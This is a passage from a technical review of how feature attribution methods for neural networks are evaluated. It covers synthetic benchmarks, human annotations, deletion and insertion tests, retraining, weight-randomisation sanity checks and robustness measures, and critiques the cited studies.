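For images, Yang and Kim introduced the BAM benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). They pasted objects into scenes and trained a network to recognise the scene, so the object should matter less than the pixels it covers. They confirmed this by removing the object, which raised the network's accuracy and, in 86.7% of the correctly classified images, its confidence. An attribution method should therefore give the object less credit than the scene behind it. When removing the object raises confidence, the object was evidence against the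 scene, so a large negative contribution is correct. A heatmap of absolute values would make that correct answer look like a mistake.

*ChaosMining* (2024) tests whether attribution methods can find a few useful inputs among many useless ones. In one task, a handful of numbers determine the output and 100 others are noise. In another, a small picture sits inside a larger image of noise or flowers. In a third, one of ten audio channels contains a spoken command. The plain gradient usually did better than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. This fits the task, which is to find the inputs the network responds to, rather than to divide up a score. Methods that multiply by the input's value give little credit to a useful number near zero, however much the network depends on it.

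All the methods also did better on networks that generalised better. A network that has memorised its training data may actually use the noise, so a faithful attribution would highlight noise and score poorly. The test can't distinguish this from an error in the attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares methods on synthetic tabular data, reports that no method was best under all conditions.

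### Inputs that help without being informative

Domeniconi and colleagues drew small circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They argue that any credit the background receives must be an error, because the background doesn't predict the class. This overlooks suppressor variables, which don't predict the label by themselves but help a model remove noise from other inputs.

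Suppose that pixel 1 contains a signal s plus noise n, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise n:

x1 = s + n, x2 = n, f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = s

The label depends on s, so x2 has no statistical relationship with it, but the best model still subtracts x2 to remove n from x1. If s = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are x1 = s + n = 4 and x2 = n = 3. With a reference input of zeros, the methods that agree on linear functions all give contributions of 4 and −3. In a photograph, a patch of background can help a model in the same way by showing how bright the light is.

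Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, studied suppressors with images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. In the simplest task, the shape determines the class. In a harder one, the shapes also move and rotate, and in another, the class depends on whether the two shapes are both bright or both dark, or one of each. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, so a pixel beside the shape carries information about the noise on the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

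Clark and colleagues ran sixteen attribution methods on three types of network. In most cases, the methods placed more credit outside the shapes when the background noise was smooth. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, beat nearly all of them on smooth backgrounds when the shapes moved or when the class depended on both shapes. Because a network may use only part of a shape, they chose measures that penalise credit outside the shapes more heavily than missing credit inside them.

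*XAI-TRIS* counts credit for suppressors as a false positive, because it defines an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By that definition, the −3 in the example is wrong. But changing x2 does change the model's output, so the −3 is faithful as a statement about the network. It misleads only somebody who reads it as "pixel 2 tells us about the label". Some of the credit outside the shapes in the *XAI-TRIS* results may therefore be correct, while the rest may be genuine error, and we can't separate the two using the answer key. Either way, the edge detector's success remains a problem for the attribution methods, at least for people who hope to find the informative pixels with them.

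### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP heatmaps to find that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined this well-known success of LRP and doubted that the network's reliance on the watermark was why the heatmap highlighted it.

They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, none did. The table shows how well the networks separated the classes, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

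| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it was no longer a reliable clue. If attributions show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out far more for these networks than for those in the second row.

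The attributions barely depended on whether the watermark had been informative in training. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. With five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, this ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it had none, however the network had been trained. Across the three conditions, the watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation between the first two groups.

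They conclude that the heatmaps mainly follow salience, meaning bright or sharply outlined structures. A test with the colour code reversed supports this. When they stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones, the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But LRP with the ε-rule and GradientSHAP, a relative of Expected Gradients, now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three conditions. Methods that multiply by the pixel's value, or by its distance from a black reference input, will give more attribution to pixels with high values. Deconvolution and LRP with the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark, so they seem to respond more to its edges.

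The conclusion that attributions are largely independent of the network is stronger than the evidence supports. The ratios were highest for the networks trained without watermarks, but the last row of the table shows that a watermark did disturb these networks' predictions, so some of the attribution to it was probably correct. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before averaging. If half the pixels in the watermark contribute 5 and the other half −5, the watermark has no overall effect on the score, but its ratio is still high. This could happen in a network that has learned to ignore the watermark. Adding up the signed contributions might have separated the groups better.

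A heatmap that highlights a watermark, or the cross in an X-ray, is still not enough to show that the network uses that mark as a clue to the class. Testing the network on pictures with and without the watermark showed clearly whether the watermark affected its predictions, without any attributions.

### Answers marked by people

Many benchmarks use human judgement as the known answer. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its most highly attributed pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Other tests measure how much the heatmap and the box overlap. In its survey of such tests, the German research centre DFKI separates comparisons with human annotation from tests on synthetic data and classes them as tests of plausibility.

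Godin and colleagues compared attributions with annotations by linguists, who had marked which letters of a word express which grammatical feature. In the Spanish word "económicas", the a marks the feminine and the s marks the plural. The annotations covered 278 combinations of word and feature for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish. If two letters marked a feature, for example, Godin and colleagues ranked all pairs of neighbouring letters in the word by their group scores. The letters the linguists had marked were among the top two groups in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and the type of network. When groups could also include letters that were not neighbours, the figure was still above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

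The agreement is far better than chance, since two guesses at a single letter in a ten-letter word would succeed only 20% of the time. This suggests that the networks had learned much of the grammar and that the method can reveal it. The disagreements are harder to interpret. In Swedish, the ending -na occurs only after certain plural endings, so it is a reliable sign of the plural, and both types of network used it. For "kronor" (the Swedish currency), the linguists marked the ending -or, but the LSTM's highest-scoring pair was k and r. Either the network combined the stem with the ending or the method was wrong, and we can't tell which from the linguists' marks.

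Grammar can also provide the known answer, without anybody marking words by hand. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because "link" is. Poerner and colleagues gave networks the words before the verb and had them predict whether it would be singular or plural. When the LSTM was right, the subject received the highest attribution 86% of the time with LRP and with single-word occlusion, 73% with gradient × input and 67% with LIMSSE. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have scored 66%. LIMSSE had done best in the test with hybrid documents, but it uses stretches of at most six words, so it can't show that a verb depends on a distant subject.

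The network may have evidence for the verb's number besides the subject. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" also signals the plural, so a method that highlights it may be right. To test whether the network uses the subject, one could change the subject from "link" to "links" and check whether the predicted verb changes too. If it does, the network uses the subject, and a method that gives the subject no credit is wrong.

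The words a person marks as relevant can differ from those a network learns to use. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network trained on these posts probably learns the name as a sign of electronics. LRP highlighted it, but the person who marked the relevant words did not, since the name has nothing to do with the subject. Scoring LRP against the human marks therefore counts this highlight as an error, even though it is probably faithful to the network.

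Sarpong and Commey report a similar gap for ERASER, a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Methods that do well on tests based on the model's own behaviour often fail to find the words people marked. This could mean that the methods are poor or that the models rely on other words.

Eye-tracking is an even less direct check on what the network uses, because it records where people look and not what they consider evidence. In the comparison of image networks by Stefani and colleagues, the results also depend on the measure of agreement. For Vision Mamba on natural images, the heatmaps covered almost the same area as people's gaze, but the correlation between the two was close to zero. Radiologists may find a network easier to trust if its heatmaps match where they look, but it could still base its diagnosis on something else in the same part of the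 scan.

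## Checking attributions by deleting and restoring inputs

We rarely know the correct attribution for a network in real use, but we can still test an attribution by removing inputs. If the top-ranked inputs matter most to the prediction, removing them should lower the score faster than removing other inputs.

### Two curves and their areas

The deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, has five steps:

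1. Rank the inputs from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the network on the original input and record the score, often the probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked input with a neutral value and record the score again. For a photograph, replace a small percentage of the pixels at a time.
4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original input is left.
5. Plot the scores against the share of inputs removed and measure the area under the curve.

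A small area is good, because it means that the score fell early. Suppose an input has four features and the scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 as they go. Between two neighbouring points, the area is the width of ¼ times the average height, so the total is

¼ · (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.325

If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55, so the attribution did better than this random order.

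The insertion test instead starts from a neutral input, such as a heavily blurred photograph, and restores the highest-ranked inputs first. In this test, a large area is good. Many researchers report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

The two tests can give conflicting results for the same ranking. An example is the network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) with an added third input that has no effect, where all three inputs are 1 and the replacement value is zero.

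| Ranking | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The first ranking is correct because it puts the unused input last. The mistake in the second ranking shows up in its deletion area but not in its insertion area. The two insertion areas are equally good because restoring x1 alone brings back the full score, so the order of the other inputs makes no difference.

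Deleting inputs from least to most important produces the insertion curve in reverse, if the replacement values are the same and both curves run to the end. This is because restoring the k most important inputs leaves the same image as removing all the others, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*.

Both tests use only the order in which the attributions rank the inputs. Attributions of 3, 2 and 1 give the same areas as attributions of 100, 2 and −50, so a good result doesn't show that the contributions have the right sizes or add up to the score.

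### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

For text, researchers often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. If the probability of a class is 0.9 for the whole review, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. Better attributions have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. However, comprehensiveness can be 0 even for a word that is sufficient by itself. If a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and either is enough for the same positive score, removing one of them doesn't change the score.

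Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also takes the sizes of the attributions into account. It compares the fall that the attributions predict with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of [ Σ I_i a_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input, such as removing a square patch. The formula as written suits attributions that are slopes. For attributions that are contributions, which already include the input's distance from its reference value, I_i in the sum should be the fraction of that distance removed.

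In the two-input network at (1, 1), suppose we remove x1, x2 or both, equally often. The score falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. Shapley values of ½ and ½ predict falls of ½, ½ and 1, so their infidelity is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6. Leave-one-out gives both inputs 0, and its infidelity is 1/3. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, for attributions of ⅓ and ⅓, which don't add up to the network's score. Gevaert and colleagues multiply each list of attributions by the constant that fits best, which turns ½ and ½ into ⅓ and ⅓, so their version tests only the attributions' relative sizes. The attributions with the lowest infidelity also depend on which removals we sample and how often.

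### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Like occlusion, these tests can produce out-of-distribution inputs, so the score may fall because the network responds oddly to the replacement values, not because evidence was removed. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem in their deletion test by removing at most 15% of the pixels.

They also repeated their tests on ImageNet using the average pixel, random noise and a blurred copy as replacements. Deletion scores with the average pixel correlated at 0.87 with those for blur and 0.85 with those for noise. For insertion, the correlation between the average pixel and noise was only 0.54, so the choice of replacement matters more in some tests than in others.

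A more careful replacement, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the neighbouring pixels. Its inventors wanted to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the class, and they reported more consistent rankings. Duan, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to more varied networks and datasets in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, and found that ROAD was no more consistent than simple comparison methods.

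### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed training a network on the altered images, so that it is tested on the same kind of image it was trained on. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes attributions for every training and test image and removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attributions.

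But the test no longer evaluates the original network. Suppose that every positive review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and that the original network uses only "superb". A faithful attribution ranks "superb" highest, so the test removes it. The new network then learns to use "masterpiece", and accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR measures whether the removed inputs held all the information about the label. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they wanted to evaluate explanations of the model, not the data.

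The new network can also learn from the pattern of removal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, removed 70% of the pixels from small photographs and retrained networks on the results. Accuracy was 0.66 when the removed pixels formed a central circle containing the object, and 0.88 when they covered the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. The centre was missing in both cases, so the higher accuracy came from the position of the gap at the edge.

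Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better under ROAR than removing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. When they removed 90% of the pixels, all three methods did worse than random on three datasets.

They explain this by the signs of the attributions. Removing the inputs with the highest attributions first leaves those with the most negative ones, which often lie on the object. This can happen when the attributions are computed for a probability instead of the score before the softmax. Suppose a patch raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the score for "parachute" by 2. If these are the only classes and their scores were equal without the patch, adding it lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.5 to 0.27. The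 patch therefore gets a negative attribution and stays in the image, and the new network can still recognise the kite from it.

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, or ranking pixels by absolute value before removing them. Instead of full retraining, they adjust only the last layer of the original network. This can be 100 times faster, and it keeps the test closer to the network being explained because the earlier layers stay the same. The table shows their ImageNet results as the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the top-ranked pixels (higher is better).

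| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient × input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Part of the argument for these tests is circular. Cai and colleagues prefer them to ROAR partly because Integrated Gradients outperforms other methods in them on small networks, as they think theory predicts. When Integrated Gradients did barely better than random on the Swin transformer, they blamed the method rather than the test.

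One of their explanations is that contributions cancel along the straight path, but inputs that matter can also get 0 for reasons unrelated to the path. For (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1), with a reference input of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs 0, although changing either one alone would change the score. Every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, including the Shapley value, does the same, because the score is 0 at both (1, 1) and the reference and the two inputs are interchangeable.

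### Does the test favour occlusion?

Leave-one-out ranks words by how much the score falls when each is deleted, so no other method can lower the score more in a test that deletes only the top-ranked word. Arras and colleagues took this into account when they compared methods on an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words.

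They deleted words from correctly classified sentences in decreasing order of relevance for the true class, which should cause mistakes. For misclassified sentences, they used increasing order, which should remove evidence against the true class and correct some mistakes. They scaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, scores 100.

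| Method | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, by probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, by score before the softmax | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The top four results in the first column are too close to rank, since the standard deviations are as high as 16. LRP-all nearly matches occlusion with far less computation. Contextual decomposition also does well, although it failed the subtraction task. Finding a few strong sentiment words is probably easier than tracing how an LSTM uses the order of two numbers.

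Most of occlusion's large advantage in the second column comes from the softmax. When occlusion uses the score before the softmax, as LRP-all does, it gets 50 and LRP-all gets 49. The probability helps because it takes the other classes' scores into account, and the true class has to overtake those classes to correct a mistake. The squared gradient does worse than random because it is never negative, so its lowest-ranked words are unimportant ones instead of ones that count against the true class.

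Occlusion's advantage may not hold when a test removes many inputs. In the three-input example above, leave-one-out gives every input 0, so it can place x3 last only by luck. In BERT, You and colleagues found that leave-one-out scored below both versions of LRP on removal tests. The size of the removed pieces also matters. Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods on images in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, and occlusion ranked 3rd when the test removed whole regions but 15th on the deletion curve. Occluding patches gives little information about how to rank the pixels inside each patch.

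### Training a network to do well on the test

If the area under the curve measures faithfulness, one could simply search for the ranking with the best area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to predict such rankings. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the network to be explained unchanged and repeats four steps:

1. The second network reads the first network's internal activations and gives every pixel a score.
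2. The method adds random noise to the scores and keeps the k pixels with the highest totals, where k is a random number.
3. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise and runs the first network on the result.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the first network originally predicted.

The average of that probability over k is the area under an insertion curve. Selecting the top k pixels is discontinuous and has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients.

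Each network took about 12 to 16 minutes to train on 10,000 photographs. The table shows insertion area minus deletion area on 1,000 other photographs.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier method of the same kind) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts each ranking in one pass, without optimising the ranking for the particular image. Using a single pass also makes Ra-NEM fast. It takes 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 for RISE.

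The paper states that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area if both use the same replacement. This is true of its deletion formula, but not of the usual deletion curve. The paper describes removing the most relevant inputs first, but its formula keeps the top d − i of d inputs, which removes the i least relevant, and then subtracts the score from 1. The result is the insertion curve, reversed and turned upside down. With the usual deletion curve, the first ranking in the three-input example has areas of 0.83 and 0.50, which don't add up to 1. Since the training always keeps the top-ranked pixels, it optimises insertion and improves the usual deletion area only indirectly.

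A high score shows that the network still assigns the image to the class when all but the top-ranked pixels are blacked out or blurred. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness for a method trained on the test than for one that was not. Training included the same replacements, so the score partly measures how well the second network has learned which altered images the first one still assigns to the class.

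The kept pixels may also create a pattern that the network recognises but didn't rely on in the original image. For a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlighted the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the network doesn't need most of the head. But a sharp outline against a blurred background may be enough for the network to recognise a hammer, even if it relied on the metal surface in the original photograph.

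Another difficulty with optimising the area is that the best small set of inputs may not be part of the best larger set. Suppose x1 alone gives a score of 0.6, and x2 and x3 together give 1 but have no effect individually. The best single input is x1 and the best pair is x2 and x3, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that real models probably often behave like this. They also say that Ra-NEM's numbers only rank the pixels and do not measure the size of each pixel's effect.

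### Soft deletion for language models

Deleting words can leave text no one would write. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a softer test for language models that also uses the sizes of the attributions. The test scales the attributions to between 0 and 1, then keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's attribution and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much the predicted distribution over the next token changes. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

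Let D_0 be the distance when every token is zero and D_keep the distance after the random removal. A second run reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to disappear, and gives D_remove. The two normalised scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, D_0 − D_keep) / D_0

Soft-NC = D_remove / D_0

They are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher scores are better for both. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because removing some tokens may change the prediction more than removing all of them.

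Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these scores. A method that gives every token 0.9 keeps about 90% of the text in the first run and removes about 90% in the second, so it can do well on both scores without distinguishing between tokens. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random attributions had the second-highest Soft-NS of the eight methods, 0.132 compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

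Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises each attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25 have an average of 0.45. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.65. The order of the attributions stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

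After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But on Soft-NC they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly.

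Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average Soft-NC on both models. On one of them, however, it would rank fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where the scores are much higher than on the other datasets. The correction also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, because a sequence with some vectors set to zero is still unlike ordinary text.

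HETA's large reported lead on a soft deletion metric should be checked in the same way. Some of that lead could come from the average size of the attributions, unless the compared methods kept similar amounts of text.

### How far the tests agree

Klein and colleagues designed the LATEC benchmark to find out how much a ranking of methods depends on the choice of test. It applies 20 measures, including 11 for faithfulness, to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The table shows how some of the 17 methods ranked on images (1 is best).

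| Method | Pixel-flipping | Deletion | Insertion | Removing regions | Infidelity | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 14 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 14.7 |

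Pixel-flipping and deletion are nearly the same test, but Integrated Gradients ranked 10th on one and 1st on the other. A researcher who ran only one of them could have reported either rank, depending on which they chose.

For each method, dataset and network, Klein and colleagues tested whether the 11 ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44% of cases on average, compared with about 10% expected for random ranks at the threshold used. By this test, the measures always agreed about Expected Gradients and never about occlusion. For ResNet50, the ranks of a method had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 14 (the number of methods that work on this network).

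Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their results support this for images and scans, but on point clouds Expected Gradients tied for 8th of 14 methods in faithfulness. LIME, the worst method on images, was the best on point clouds. One reason may be that point clouds have fewer inputs, so LIME's additive formula has less to fit.

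Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most measures on eight image datasets. Methods that produce coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, tended to do well on different measures from methods that produce fine ones. Which of two methods did better could also change with the dataset. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of images by most measures, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images.

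Duan and colleagues tested eight methods on 13 networks trained on four datasets, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. The order of the methods changed greatly with the network, the dataset and the direction of removal. It stayed much the same across different stages of one training run, which suggests that the changes are not just noise. Gevaert and colleagues had found the two directions largely redundant and suggested using only one to save time, but the results of Duan and colleagues are a reason to use both.

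Recent studies disagree about how Integrated Gradients compares with the plain gradient, even on the same type of network. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, Møller and colleagues found that the two scored nearly the same, at 0.397 and 0.396. Cai and colleagues, using their test with an adjusted last layer, found a wide gap, with scores of 21.5 and 2.8.

Klein and colleagues average the ranks from many tests, which makes the outcome depend less on any one test. But nearly all of their 11 faithfulness measures alter the input and run the network again, so averaging cannot remove an error caused by how the network responds to altered inputs.

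## Randomisation tests, disagreement and impossibility results

Unlike deletion tests, which alter the input, randomisation tests keep the same photograph and randomise the network's weights. The weights store what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same when they become random can't be showing that learning.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this parameter randomisation test. It has four steps:

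1. Compute the heatmap for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when all the network's weights were randomised. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this randomisation test.

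Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several rounds of scrambling. The rank correlation with the original attributions stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. Suppose three pixels have values of 10, 1 and 0, with slopes of 1, −2 and 3 in the trained network and −2, 3 and 1 in the scrambled one. Gradient × input gives 10, −2 and 0 for the trained network and −20, 3 and 0 for the scrambled one. The order by absolute value is the same, but the order with signs is reversed. A heatmap of absolute values can therefore look convincing mainly because it resembles the photograph.

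In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but the Integrated Gradients heatmap still clearly showed the shape of a handwritten digit. A reader could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

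### What passing or failing means

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly on that test. In their own occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test.

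One reason is noise. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common similarity measure, is close to zero for two unrelated noisy images, so a method that returned new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score on a randomisation test. Gradients are noisy too, so some of their apparent success may have nothing to do with the weights.

Another reason is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the photograph, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two regions have equally many active neurons, but those in the first are ten times as active. When random weights give the first region a positive total, the second region's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In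 networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, scrambling that layer may barely affect the scores.

This defence is weaker once every weight is random, but some similarity may be legitimate even then. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a random one-layer convolutional network, the gradient is constant across uniform regions and differs at edges, so a faithful heatmap would show edges, as an edge detector does.

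The choice of similarity measure can also determine the outcome. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares heatmaps for 28 images before and after scrambling all the weights of a vision transformer. The last column gives the overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the two heatmaps, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
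| Grad-CAM, adapted to tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout, adapted | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE fails and Integrated Gradients does best when measured by cosine similarity, but RISE does best when measured by overlap. The paper's claim that Integrated Gradients is the most sensitive to the weights on every measure doesn't match these results. Cosine similarity is high for any two positive heatmaps whose values vary little across the image. For example, it is 0.9999 for (100, 101, 102) and (102, 101, 100), even though the order is reversed.

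The order in which layers are randomised also matters. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising one layer alone gave a rank correlation of 0.92. Randomising layers successively until that layer was reached gave 0.02 when starting from the top and −0.18 when starting from the bottom.

The task also affects the outcome of a randomisation test. Many photographs contain one object in the middle, which both a trained and a random network may respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains networks to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version of the test.

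*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the attributions over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage that noisy attributions have in the test. Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network at once and measures whether the heatmap becomes more complex, so it doesn't need a layer order or a similarity measure. But scrambling doesn't always make the heatmap more complex. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully scrambled ResNet-50 no longer depended on which image regions were present, and LIME and KernelSHAP correctly gave constant heatmaps.

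Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights have any effect on the heatmap. A failure can then expose a method that ignores the network, but a pass means little. The test is still common. For example, Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM passes it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that its method, SplitLRP, gives almost identical heatmaps after the last three layers of VGG16 are scrambled, but treats this only as supplementary evidence.

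### Robustness

Robustness tests measure whether similar inputs receive similar attributions. One common version takes nearby training examples with the same predicted class as the input and records the largest difference between their attributions and the input's.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the instability found by such tests often comes from the network rather than the attribution method. When they added slight noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. Since the network classified the copies differently, there was little reason to expect their attributions to match, even though the copies looked alike to a person.

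They therefore call two inputs similar only if they are close together and produce nearly the same score for the predicted class. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces such inputs. The new measure is the average distance between their attributions and the original image's. To test it, they trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy), the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

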